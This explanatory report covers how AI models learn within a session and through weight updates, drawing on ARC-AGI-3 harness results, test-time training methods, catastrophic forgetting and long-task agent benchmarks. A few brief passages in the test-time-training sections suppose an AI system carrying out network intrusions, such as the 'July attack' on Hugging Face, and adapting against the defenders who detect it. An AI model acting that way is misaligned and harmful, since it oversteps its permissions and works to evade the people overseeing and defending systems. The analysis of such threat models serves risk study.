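In-context learning is fast partly because its mistakes do little harm. A training step changes weights the model uses for everything else, so developers keep each step small and average over many examples. In-context learning changes only the activations, which affect a single session, so the model can change its plan immediately after one surprising result.

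For the same reason, what the model learns disappears with the activations unless the model saves it in a note. A second copy playing the same game at the same time has the same weights but a different context, so it learns nothing from the first copy's mistakes until the software gives it the first copy's notes.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small video games that test this kind of learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so they lack many of the clues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. They rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. Each game's first level is easy, and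 later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game once. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person finishes them all. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A typical tester falls well short of that baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

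An AI system's score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions ÷ AI system's actions)²,

so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Systems that beat the baseline earn a small bonus, up to a limit. The test ends if the system takes five times as many actions as the baseline. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total.

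Because of this formula, systems with different weaknesses can get the same score. A system scores 40% if it matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck because it has not understood part of the game. A system that learns the game slowly also scores 40% if it finishes all five levels but takes 1.58 times as many actions as the baseline.

The table shows how the record has changed since the benchmark's release. Its figures come from *ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). All the models used the same standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and context.

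| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before July 24 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The newer models may be better at learning in general, or they may have had more practice on similar games. A developer could provide such practice by having a model invent huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmarks' usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

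ARC-AGI-3 makes the shortcut harder to use, because its private games differ greatly from the public ones. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Still, nobody outside the companies knows what the models practised on. If practice explains much of the rise, the scores partly support premise 1 of the fragility argument, that competence depends on past experience.

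With OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish a game might need far more exploration than a person.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took, and prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. Testers may therefore press keys just to see what happens. A model can think for a long time before each move, and thinking doesn't count as an action.

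Action efficiency therefore measures sample efficiency, not how quickly a system adapts in clock time. It also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What the model gets to keep

How well a model learns a game also depends on what its harness keeps between moves. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned privately before each action, and the software then deleted that reasoning. The model could still see past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but OpenAI says the model had to figure out the game anew with each action.

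The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid takes 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the model could look back over at most 42 pictures, but one long level can take a person about 50 actions.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older parts of the record instead of deleting them. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra with the same two features, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

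| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning before each move hardly affects how well the model does, probably because it has to work out the rules only once. In the standard harness, it has to reconstruct them from its notes every time, so more reasoning helps. However, Astra did twice as well in that harness with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because it reasoned in its visible replies instead, which the harness keeps.

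OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so it is unclear which matters more. The adapter run still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. This suggests good summaries of earlier play account for much of the result.

These settings explain the 99.9% figure that circulated when Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

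For premise 3, the gap means that a model's weights alone don't determine how fast it adapts. Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, but it learned in context, and the harness determined how much of that learning survived until the next move. A low score may therefore reflect a bad memory system, which a developer can replace without any training. General memory features differ from help that people design for particular games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% in another, so the strategy that people had built into it did not transfer.

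ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that every company's model should face the same conditions, The Decoder reports. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games while choosing for itself what to write down. The adapter is the better guide to how well a company's product will learn within a session. The standard harness is closer to what a model faces when it has to pass its knowledge to another copy or a later session, because only visible notes carry over.

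Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving coloured parts of a machine in a certain order. When a different harness let it run code, it stored its knowledge as programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

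Models still score lower when they have to rely on notes. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% on the standard harness suggests that the gap is shrinking, at least for the best model.

### People and models in the same games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families with 32 people who learned small grid games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games, all with nine levels. Objects appeared as coloured squares, and the players had to find out what each colour did. The models received the colours and positions as text. Their weights were fixed, but their earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

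DeepSeek V3.2's record of one game shows how it learned step by step. At first the model didn't know which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, it inferred that the goal was probably to pick up the orange object and take it to the green one. Later it touched a gold object and died. It considered that the gold object might be a treasure, then guessed that the object was an enemy.

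The paper counts solved levels in two ways that give opposite impressions of the best model. In the table, DDQN is a reinforcement-learning program that starts with no knowledge and learns by updating its weights.

| Player | Levels solved, main text | Levels solved, appendix | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 76% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 87% | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 80% | 78 |
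| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 50% | 61 |
| DDQN | 28% | 47% | 4,657 |

The main text's figures count every level in the games. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, so they got to try every level. A model had to win twice in a row to advance, so if it got stuck early, all the later levels counted against it. The appendix seems to leave out levels that a model never reached, which helps models that saw only the early ones. A fair figure for DeepSeek V3.2 is probably between the two, which would put it within about ten points of the human figure. Botos and colleagues say the same of the best models on most games.

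The last column averages each game's median and includes only levels that the player solved, which is why the weakest model looks so quick. The strong models' similarity to people is real, although the game paused while a model thought, and people had only 60 seconds per level.

DDQN needed about 64 times as many steps as people on average. The ratio ranged from about 4 in a game called Helper to nearly 400 in a simplified version of *Zelda*. In the appendix, EfficientZero V2, the Atari program from the previous section, averaged 173 steps, close to the human average, but only after training on three easier levels that the researchers designed for each game. With that training included, its learning times were about as far from the human ones as DDQN's.

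The language models also had a head start. They knew a lot about games from pretraining, and the prompt described grid games in general and gave hints about finding the rules. The games' code is public, so some of it may have been in their training data. But premise 3 is about systems that have already been trained. Some people had argued that the human advantage would shrink once a machine had comparable prior knowledge, and in small games like these, most of that advantage has disappeared.

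Learning in context seems to depend heavily on explicit reasoning. With reasoning switched off and removed from the record, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels instead of 65%. This doesn't show how much remembering past reasoning helps, because the model also stopped reasoning about the current move.

### When the rules change

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same while the player learns them, so there is no drift in the tracking model's sense. Nothing happens between moves, and many games let the player undo a mistake. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

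The number of steps a model needs gives a rough idea of how much change it could cope with. Suppose a model takes 70 steps to win an unfamiliar game and 50 for each later win, roughly what the stronger models in *Reason to Play* needed. If the rules change completely every 1,000 steps, it wins only about 2% less often than if they never changed. If they change every 100 steps, it wins 20% less often, and if they change every 60 steps, it never wins. The tracking model's performance didn't drop off suddenly like this, because a slightly outdated estimate is still useful, while a half-understood game may produce no wins.

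This calculation assumes the model notices every change immediately, but noticing a change is harder than learning the first rule. Suppose 100 moves have supported the old rule, each by odds of four to one. A learner that believes rules never change would need 100 contrary moves to get back to even odds, while one that allows a 1% chance of a change before every move would need about four. Good scores in games with fixed rules can't show which kind of learner a model is.

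Some of the later levels in *Reason to Play* come close to testing this. In Helper, the player first gets food to other characters, but in later levels has to eat the food after they have processed it. In Avoid George, giving candy to annoyed citizens calms them at first, but in later levels makes them disappear. According to the appendix, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 93% of Helper levels and 67% of Avoid George levels, compared with 79% and 63% for people. But these averages include levels from before the changes, and the player can take the start of a new level as a sign to expect something new.

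Some models relied too heavily on what had worked before. After a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one. In levels with random movement, the smaller models also failed to react when other characters were in new positions. Botos and colleagues found less of this repetition in the larger Qwen models and almost none in the DeepSeek models.

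Notes from practice can also be a poor guide to physical tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later, then was tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in the rack. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect scores in the grid games with the adapter, averaged 46.1 out of 100. The main difficulty was grasping objects, a skill that may be hard to improve through written instructions.

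A few of the grid games also change in response to the player's success. In Chase, the player catches birds, and each caught bird leaves a carcass. Another bird that touches the carcass turns into a predator that hunts the player. Each catch can therefore make the game more dangerous, which is a small-scale example of induced change. DeepSeek V3.2 still solved 89% of the Chase levels by the appendix's count, compared with 54% for people, who had only a minute per level.

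But the birds always react the same way, so a player can learn their reaction like any other rule. Human opponents can change how they react once they see what the player has learned.

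## What does updating a model's weights during use add?

A language model that learns a grid game from its context still has the same weights when the game ends. Test-time training changes some of the weights during use, based on the material the task supplies. This can help when a model doesn't learn enough from reading that material, but each update takes time and may teach the model something false.

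### From examples to an update

Suppose a puzzle comes with three solved examples, each an input grid and an output grid, and a fourth input to solve. In-context learning puts the three examples in the model's input and asks for the fourth output. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, first turn the same examples into practice:

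1. Hide the output of one example and show the model the other two as a guide. Doing this for each example in turn gives three practice problems with known answers.
2. Make more problems by rotating or flipping the grids, reordering the examples and swapping colours.
3. Have the model predict each hidden output, and adjust weights to reduce its error. The adjustments go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed.
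4. Answer the real question with the adapter in place and the examples still in context.
5. Discard the adapter, or keep it for later tasks.

Updating the weights during use gives the model no new facts, but it does give it repeated practice with corrections. If the model only reads the examples in its context and misinterprets them, it receives no correction. When it trains on those examples, it has to predict an output that has been hidden, and a wrong prediction changes the weights. A rule that the model first treated as very unlikely can then become the one it rates most likely.

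When a task has no solved examples, a model can train on feedback from a program that checks its answers, for example by running code the model wrote. Without such a program, the model can train by predicting the next word of a text, solving a task that a computer generates from the input, or comparing several of its own answers.

### Practice without labels

The idea is much older than language models. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes an early version called *local learning*, which trains a model on the training examples most similar to each new input before making a prediction about that input.

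*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies test-time training to images that differ from the training data. The network learns to recognise objects and to tell whether a computer has rotated a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The computer knows the angle, so the rotation task needs no human labels. Both tasks share the network's early layers. When a new picture arrives, the method trains those layers on the rotation task using that picture, then classifies it.

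The standard version takes ten training steps per picture and then restores the old weights. An online version takes one step and keeps the new weights. On pictures with severe simulated noise, blur or bad weather, the online version was more than three times as accurate as an ordinary network for many kinds of damage, and its accuracy on undamaged pictures was only 0.1% lower. It needed many pictures to achieve this. Its accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 pictures and was still rising at 50,000. In another test, where the noise gradually grew stronger, every method became less accurate, but the online version declined more slowly than a fixed network.

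Practice on rotation helps only if the weight changes that reduce rotation errors also reduce classification errors. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. Across 75 sets of damaged pictures, the standard method's improvement correlated at 0.93 with how closely the two tasks' gradients agreed. In a test on video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs but didn't change on airplanes. Many airplane pictures had black margins that revealed the angle, and it is often impossible to tell whether a picture of a plane in an empty sky has been turned.

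### How much does it add to context?

Akyürek and colleagues tested their method on ARC, a set of static puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model with 8 billion weights solved 18.3% of the public validation puzzles with the examples in context and 47.1% with test-time training. Training may not account for the whole gain, because the 47.1% result also used a vote among answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle.

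BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, offers a cleaner comparison. With ten examples of each task and no voting, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Training on each example without showing the model the others reached only 51.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model to use the examples together. Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points on twelve tasks but fell by at least that much on two, including evaluating logical expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%.

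*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would become the main way language-model systems improve on tasks outside their pretraining. Better in-context reasoning has since proved to be another way. Akyürek and colleagues list a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, compared with 62.8% for their own best combination of methods. The high ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 also came from learning in context.

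Updating weights may help less for models that already learn well from context. In a test on 80 ARC puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights caught up with one three times its size after test-time training, which suggests that the weaker model had more to gain.

### Models that write their own lessons

In the methods described so far, people decide how to turn the input into training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which the model makes this decision by writing a "self-edit", which contains training material or settings for its own update. To teach the model to write good self-edits, the researchers sample several, apply each to a copy of the model and test the copies. They then train the model to write self-edits like the ones that worked.

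In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a short passage, wrote about it, trained on that writing, and then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's list of its implications | 39.7% |
| The same, with implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
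| The same, with the model's own implications after SEAL training | 47.0% |
| Rewritten versions of the passage, without SEAL training | 49.4% |
| Rewritten versions after SEAL training | 55.6% |

Training on the passage barely helped, although Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand in context. Reading a text once in context worked far better than training on it directly, but updating the weights lets the model answer some questions when the text is no longer in context. Asking the model for rewrites instead of implications also helped more than SEAL training did, so much of the result depends on the prompt.

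In the second experiment, which used ARC puzzles, self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time after SEAL training, compared with 20% before it and 0% for in-context learning. But there were only eight test puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with a good training recipe. The 72.5% therefore measures how often the model chose suitable settings from a set of options. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that SEAL only lets the model choose training data and settings.

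SEAL also needs a test with known answers for every passage or puzzle it learns from. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in context, but a model that misread the passage would probably write a bad test too.

### Learning from agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, this raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 12.9% to 40.2%.

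Before training, the model's most common answer was right for 37% of the questions, far more often than a single answer was. The model could therefore gain most of those points just by learning to give its most common answer every time. But training can also raise a model's score above that of its original majority vote. In another competition, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above it.

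Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. On the MATH-500 test, the smaller model initially solved 25.9% of the easiest questions and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is odd if the problem was a lack of mathematical skill. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest questions, and its answers to them were 73% shorter. Before training, it may have known how to solve many of them but failed to reach a clear answer. On the hardest questions, where knowledge probably matters more, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

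Zuo and colleagues report that 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct at the start, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly get a reward of 0. But when the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

Training can then strengthen the error, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If each round of training rewards that wrong answer and multiplies its odds by 1.5, then after four rounds its share rises to 77% and the right answer's falls to 11%. The paper's remedy is to check answers with an outside tool before counting the votes.

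More samples help only with some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases in which the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases in which it is right but loses the vote because there are too few samples. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 25% of the time, the wrong answer comes out ahead in about 27% of 64-sample votes and about 4% of 640-sample votes. If the most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only make it more certain that the wrong answer will be rewarded. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can happen on complex problems, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

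### Training while reading

A model can train on a long text as it reads, because each new word shows whether the model predicted it well. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use this signal to replace part of a model's working memory. Their 3-billion-weight model can look back directly over only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it takes a training step on the text it has just read, so what it learned from older text remains in its weights.

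This works badly with an ordinary pretrained model, because pretraining prepares the weights for use as they are. Let *W*₀ be the starting weights, ℓ*ₜ*(*W*) the error on token *t* with weights *W*, and *η* the size of a training step. If the model updates after every token, its weights change by

*Wₜ* = *Wₜ*₋₁ − *η*·(slope of ℓ*ₜ* at *Wₜ*₋₁).

Ordinary pretraining chooses the starting weights *W*₀ to minimize the average of ℓ*ₜ*(*W*₀). Tandon and colleagues choose them to minimize the average of ℓ*ₜ*(*Wₜ*₋₁), the error the model makes while it updates. They run the updates on each training text and adjust the starting weights to make the updates work better. In a small test with a very simple network, updating barely helped from ordinary starting weights, but from the adjusted ones it worked almost as well as full attention, which lets a model look back at all the earlier text.

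With 128,000 tokens of context, the full-sized model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and its predictions improved with longer context in the same way. It also avoids storing the whole text, which would take up about 41 gigabytes at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculates for Llama 3 70B.

The weights keep a compressed version of the text, much as a student may remember the main ideas of a lecture but not its first word. That is enough for many predictions, but the system may fail to recall an exact password that appeared once, 100,000 tokens earlier.

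### The cost of an update

In the recovery-time formula, an update needs both experience and computing time. The methods differ greatly in both.

| Method | Experience | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, online version | Unlabelled pictures, with gains still growing at 50,000 | One step per picture |
| Akyürek and colleagues, ARC | 2 to 7 solved examples, expanded to at most 250 practice problems | About 7 minutes per puzzle on one A100 graphics chip, including the answer |
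| Zweiger and colleagues, passages | One passage | 30 to 45 seconds to apply and test a self-edit, after about 12 hours on two H100 chips to learn how to write them |
| Zuo and colleagues, AIME | Questions without answers | 64 answers per question in each of 80 rounds, on eight A100 chips |
| Tandon and colleagues | About 1,000 tokens of text | One step during reading |

Seven minutes is a long wait between moves in a game, but it is short compared with the time people usually take to respond to events. In the two days that Hugging Face took to end the July attack, a single chip could have completed about 400 updates like those for ARC. A leading model is much larger and would need many more chips. Even then, the main limit would probably be a lack of information about what the defenders were doing, and 400 updates on the same few observations can't add any.

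### Keeping the update

Discarding an update protects the model's other skills but loses what the model learned. Whether keeping the update does harm depends on how similar the tasks are. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one shared adapter for many ARC puzzles, their model solved 24% fewer than when each puzzle had its own adapter. The puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so practice on one can interfere with another. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. For example, practice at ordering five objects also helped with ordering three.

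In Zuo and colleagues' tests, training on one benchmark improved scores on the others, although most were mathematics tests. The method did not always help, even on the questions used for training. The 7-billion-weight mathematics model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, later updates gradually reduced its accuracy on earlier passages. Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of the network's blocks, to limit computation. They give each of those blocks a second layer that stays fixed, to try to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

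### When the model's own actions produce the data

In all these experiments, the pictures, puzzles, passages and questions stayed the same whatever the model answered. A system that changes its surroundings would have to train on data that its own actions helped produce, and some of these signals would then be useless.

The rotation task and other exercises that use only the inputs can help with a covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. They can't teach a fund that its orders have grown large enough to move prices. The same order in the same market now has a different result, so the fund has to see the results of its orders to learn this.

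Voting could make things worse. If the fund's model makes 64 forecasts using weights from before the change, it will probably predict in most of them that the next order won't move the price. Training would then reward that mistake.

Held-out examples are more promising. The fund could hide the price change after one of its recent trades, have the model predict it from the other trades, and correct the error. This works only with trades made after the rule changed, since older ones reflect the old rule. It also covers only the kinds of trade the fund has made. If it has always bought in small lots, its records can't show how a very large order would affect the price.

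SEAL could use the same records to test many self-edits against the results of past trades, without needing new trades. But with only ten noisy results, the best-scoring self-edit might just fit the noise.

Next-token training has a different weakness, which is that it can reinforce a model's own mistakes. A log of the fund's trades contains real feedback, because the market determines the prices that follow each order. But the log also contains the model's orders, and training the model to predict them makes it more likely to repeat them, including the bad ones. Tandon and colleagues' method trains on the model's own output whenever the model has written enough to fill a batch. In Sinha and colleagues' addition test, earlier errors in the context made later errors more likely for some models, and training on those errors could make the effect last longer. Developers could avoid this by training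 the model to predict the results of its actions but not the actions themselves.

Accurate results don't always help either, since retraining on them made the video platform's error grow when *e* was 1.2.

Sometimes an AI system never learns the result of its actions. If it loses access to a network after a failed intrusion, for example, it may never find out which action led to its detection. It can still update its weights, but it has no evidence about what to change.

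## Do systems keep what they learn over days and weeks?

Most of the weight updates described in the last section lasted for only one puzzle or text. A system that works for weeks in a changing environment has to keep its updates, but a long series of them can erase old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also make the network worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

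### How an update erases old knowledge

A network forgets because it uses the same weights for many things. For example, a tiny network with two weights might compute *w*₁·*x*₁ + *w*₂·*x*₂. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). Suppose it then has to learn that the answer to (1, 0) is 3. Training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3, because the second is multiplied by 0. The network now gets the new input right but answers 4 to the old one.

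The network can get both answers right with weights of 3 and −1. Training on the two examples together would find those weights, but training on the new example alone doesn't, because that example contains no information about the old answer.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. When they trained all the weights, the model's score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they trained only an adapter, the score still fell by 71%. An adapter adds new weights and leaves the old ones intact, but it affects the answer to every question, including those the model could already answer.

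### How a network stops learning

Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training can push a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for every input. Small changes to those weights then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent does not change them and the unit stays dormant. Weights also tend to grow during long training. A correction of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

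The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024). They trained image networks on thousands of small tasks, each to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a falling score would mean the network was losing its ability to learn. The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse, whatever the size of the corrections made during training.

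In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones so that forgetting couldn't explain the result. Once it had learned 40 kinds, it began to fall behind a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. By the end it was 5% less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking ant are closer to the fragility argument, because an agent that changes how it walks also changes the data it learns from. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, a standard reinforcement-learning method did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then declined, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

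The same paper offers a remedy, continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a tiny share of little-used units at every step. With it, the picture networks kept learning, apparently indefinitely. The ant largely did too when the researchers also added a slight penalty on large weights. In the test with pairs of pictures, such a penalty was enough by itself.

Those networks were small and mostly worked with images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its error fell. Training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier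 for the larger models to learn, but eventually every model became slower at learning it. The smallest began to slow after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. Plasticity loss also appeared when the languages were mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages are not the only cause.

Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but the increase was less than proportional to their size. The exact relationship matters a great deal for leading models, which have perhaps 5 trillion weights, or 60,000 times as many as the 83-million model. Their plasticity loss would begin after about 70 trillion tokens, an amount companies already use in pretraining, if the onset grew with the square root of size, and after about 1,900 trillion if it grew with size to the power 0.8. Both figures are very long extrapolations from small models, so it is unclear whether plasticity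 loss limits any system in use today.

### Protecting old knowledge

Developers can reduce forgetting by replaying old examples alongside the new ones, as in the two-weight network. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting and allows faster learning. Without replay, developers can limit forgetting by making small corrections, but then they need many more of them.

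A model can also generate its own replay data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model. They mixed the new material with some of the model's original training data and the unmodified model's answers to ordinary chat prompts.

Lin and colleagues object that the more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse. Old data can also become false as the world changes. Replaying trades from when a growing fund was small, for example, would teach the model again that its orders don't move prices. A person or program has to decide which old examples are still true.

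The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on examples written by others, with equal or better results on the new task. They attribute this to the model practising on its own outputs, which keeps it closer to what it already does. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation, since the distance between a model's new and old behaviour predicted how much it forgot. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights also adapted more slowly with reinforcement learning. Training a system to keep up with fast changes may therefore mean more forgetting.

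Another approach is to store new knowledge in weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a million memory slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the fact used most relative to ordinary text. The model learned at least as many facts as with ordinary training, and its score on the other questions fell by 11% instead of 89%.

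The same method can also move documents from context into weights. After training on 1,824 passages, one at a time and each in many rewritten versions, the model could answer questions about them without seeing them. A deployed system could train on its own notes in the same way at the end of each day. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds similar memory slots to models that have already finished pretraining, and reports fast learning with little forgetting. These tests mostly involve recalling facts. A skill such as negotiating probably depends on weights that the model uses for many other things, so it may be harder to keep in separate slots.

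### Keeping notes instead

A system can avoid both problems by leaving its weights unchanged and writing down what it learns. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six series of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and loses points for each exploratory query. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

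Each system worked on the problems both with and without its earlier experience. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context.

Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that plain context works better than special memory systems. With GPT-5.4, full context gained 20.1%, and Mem0, a program that retrieves the most relevant memories, gained 20.2% for the same cost. The other memory systems did worse. A notepad gained 7.8%, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost.

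Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. When a series switched to a new variant, GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on the first problem and improved only with practice on that variant. It relearned after each change more than it carried over what it knew. These models date from the first months of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

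### Twelve hours on one task

The problems in that benchmark are fairly short. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company ByteDance, followed agents for half a day at a time. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rebuild the version-control program git in another programming language. On average, a task took human experts 57 hours of recorded effort.

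An agent can test its work any number of times and can also submit it to a judge program, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback. Five models tried each task three times, for 12 hours each time. Their weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only in context and through the files they saved. The table shows the average of the best scores so far, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
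|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
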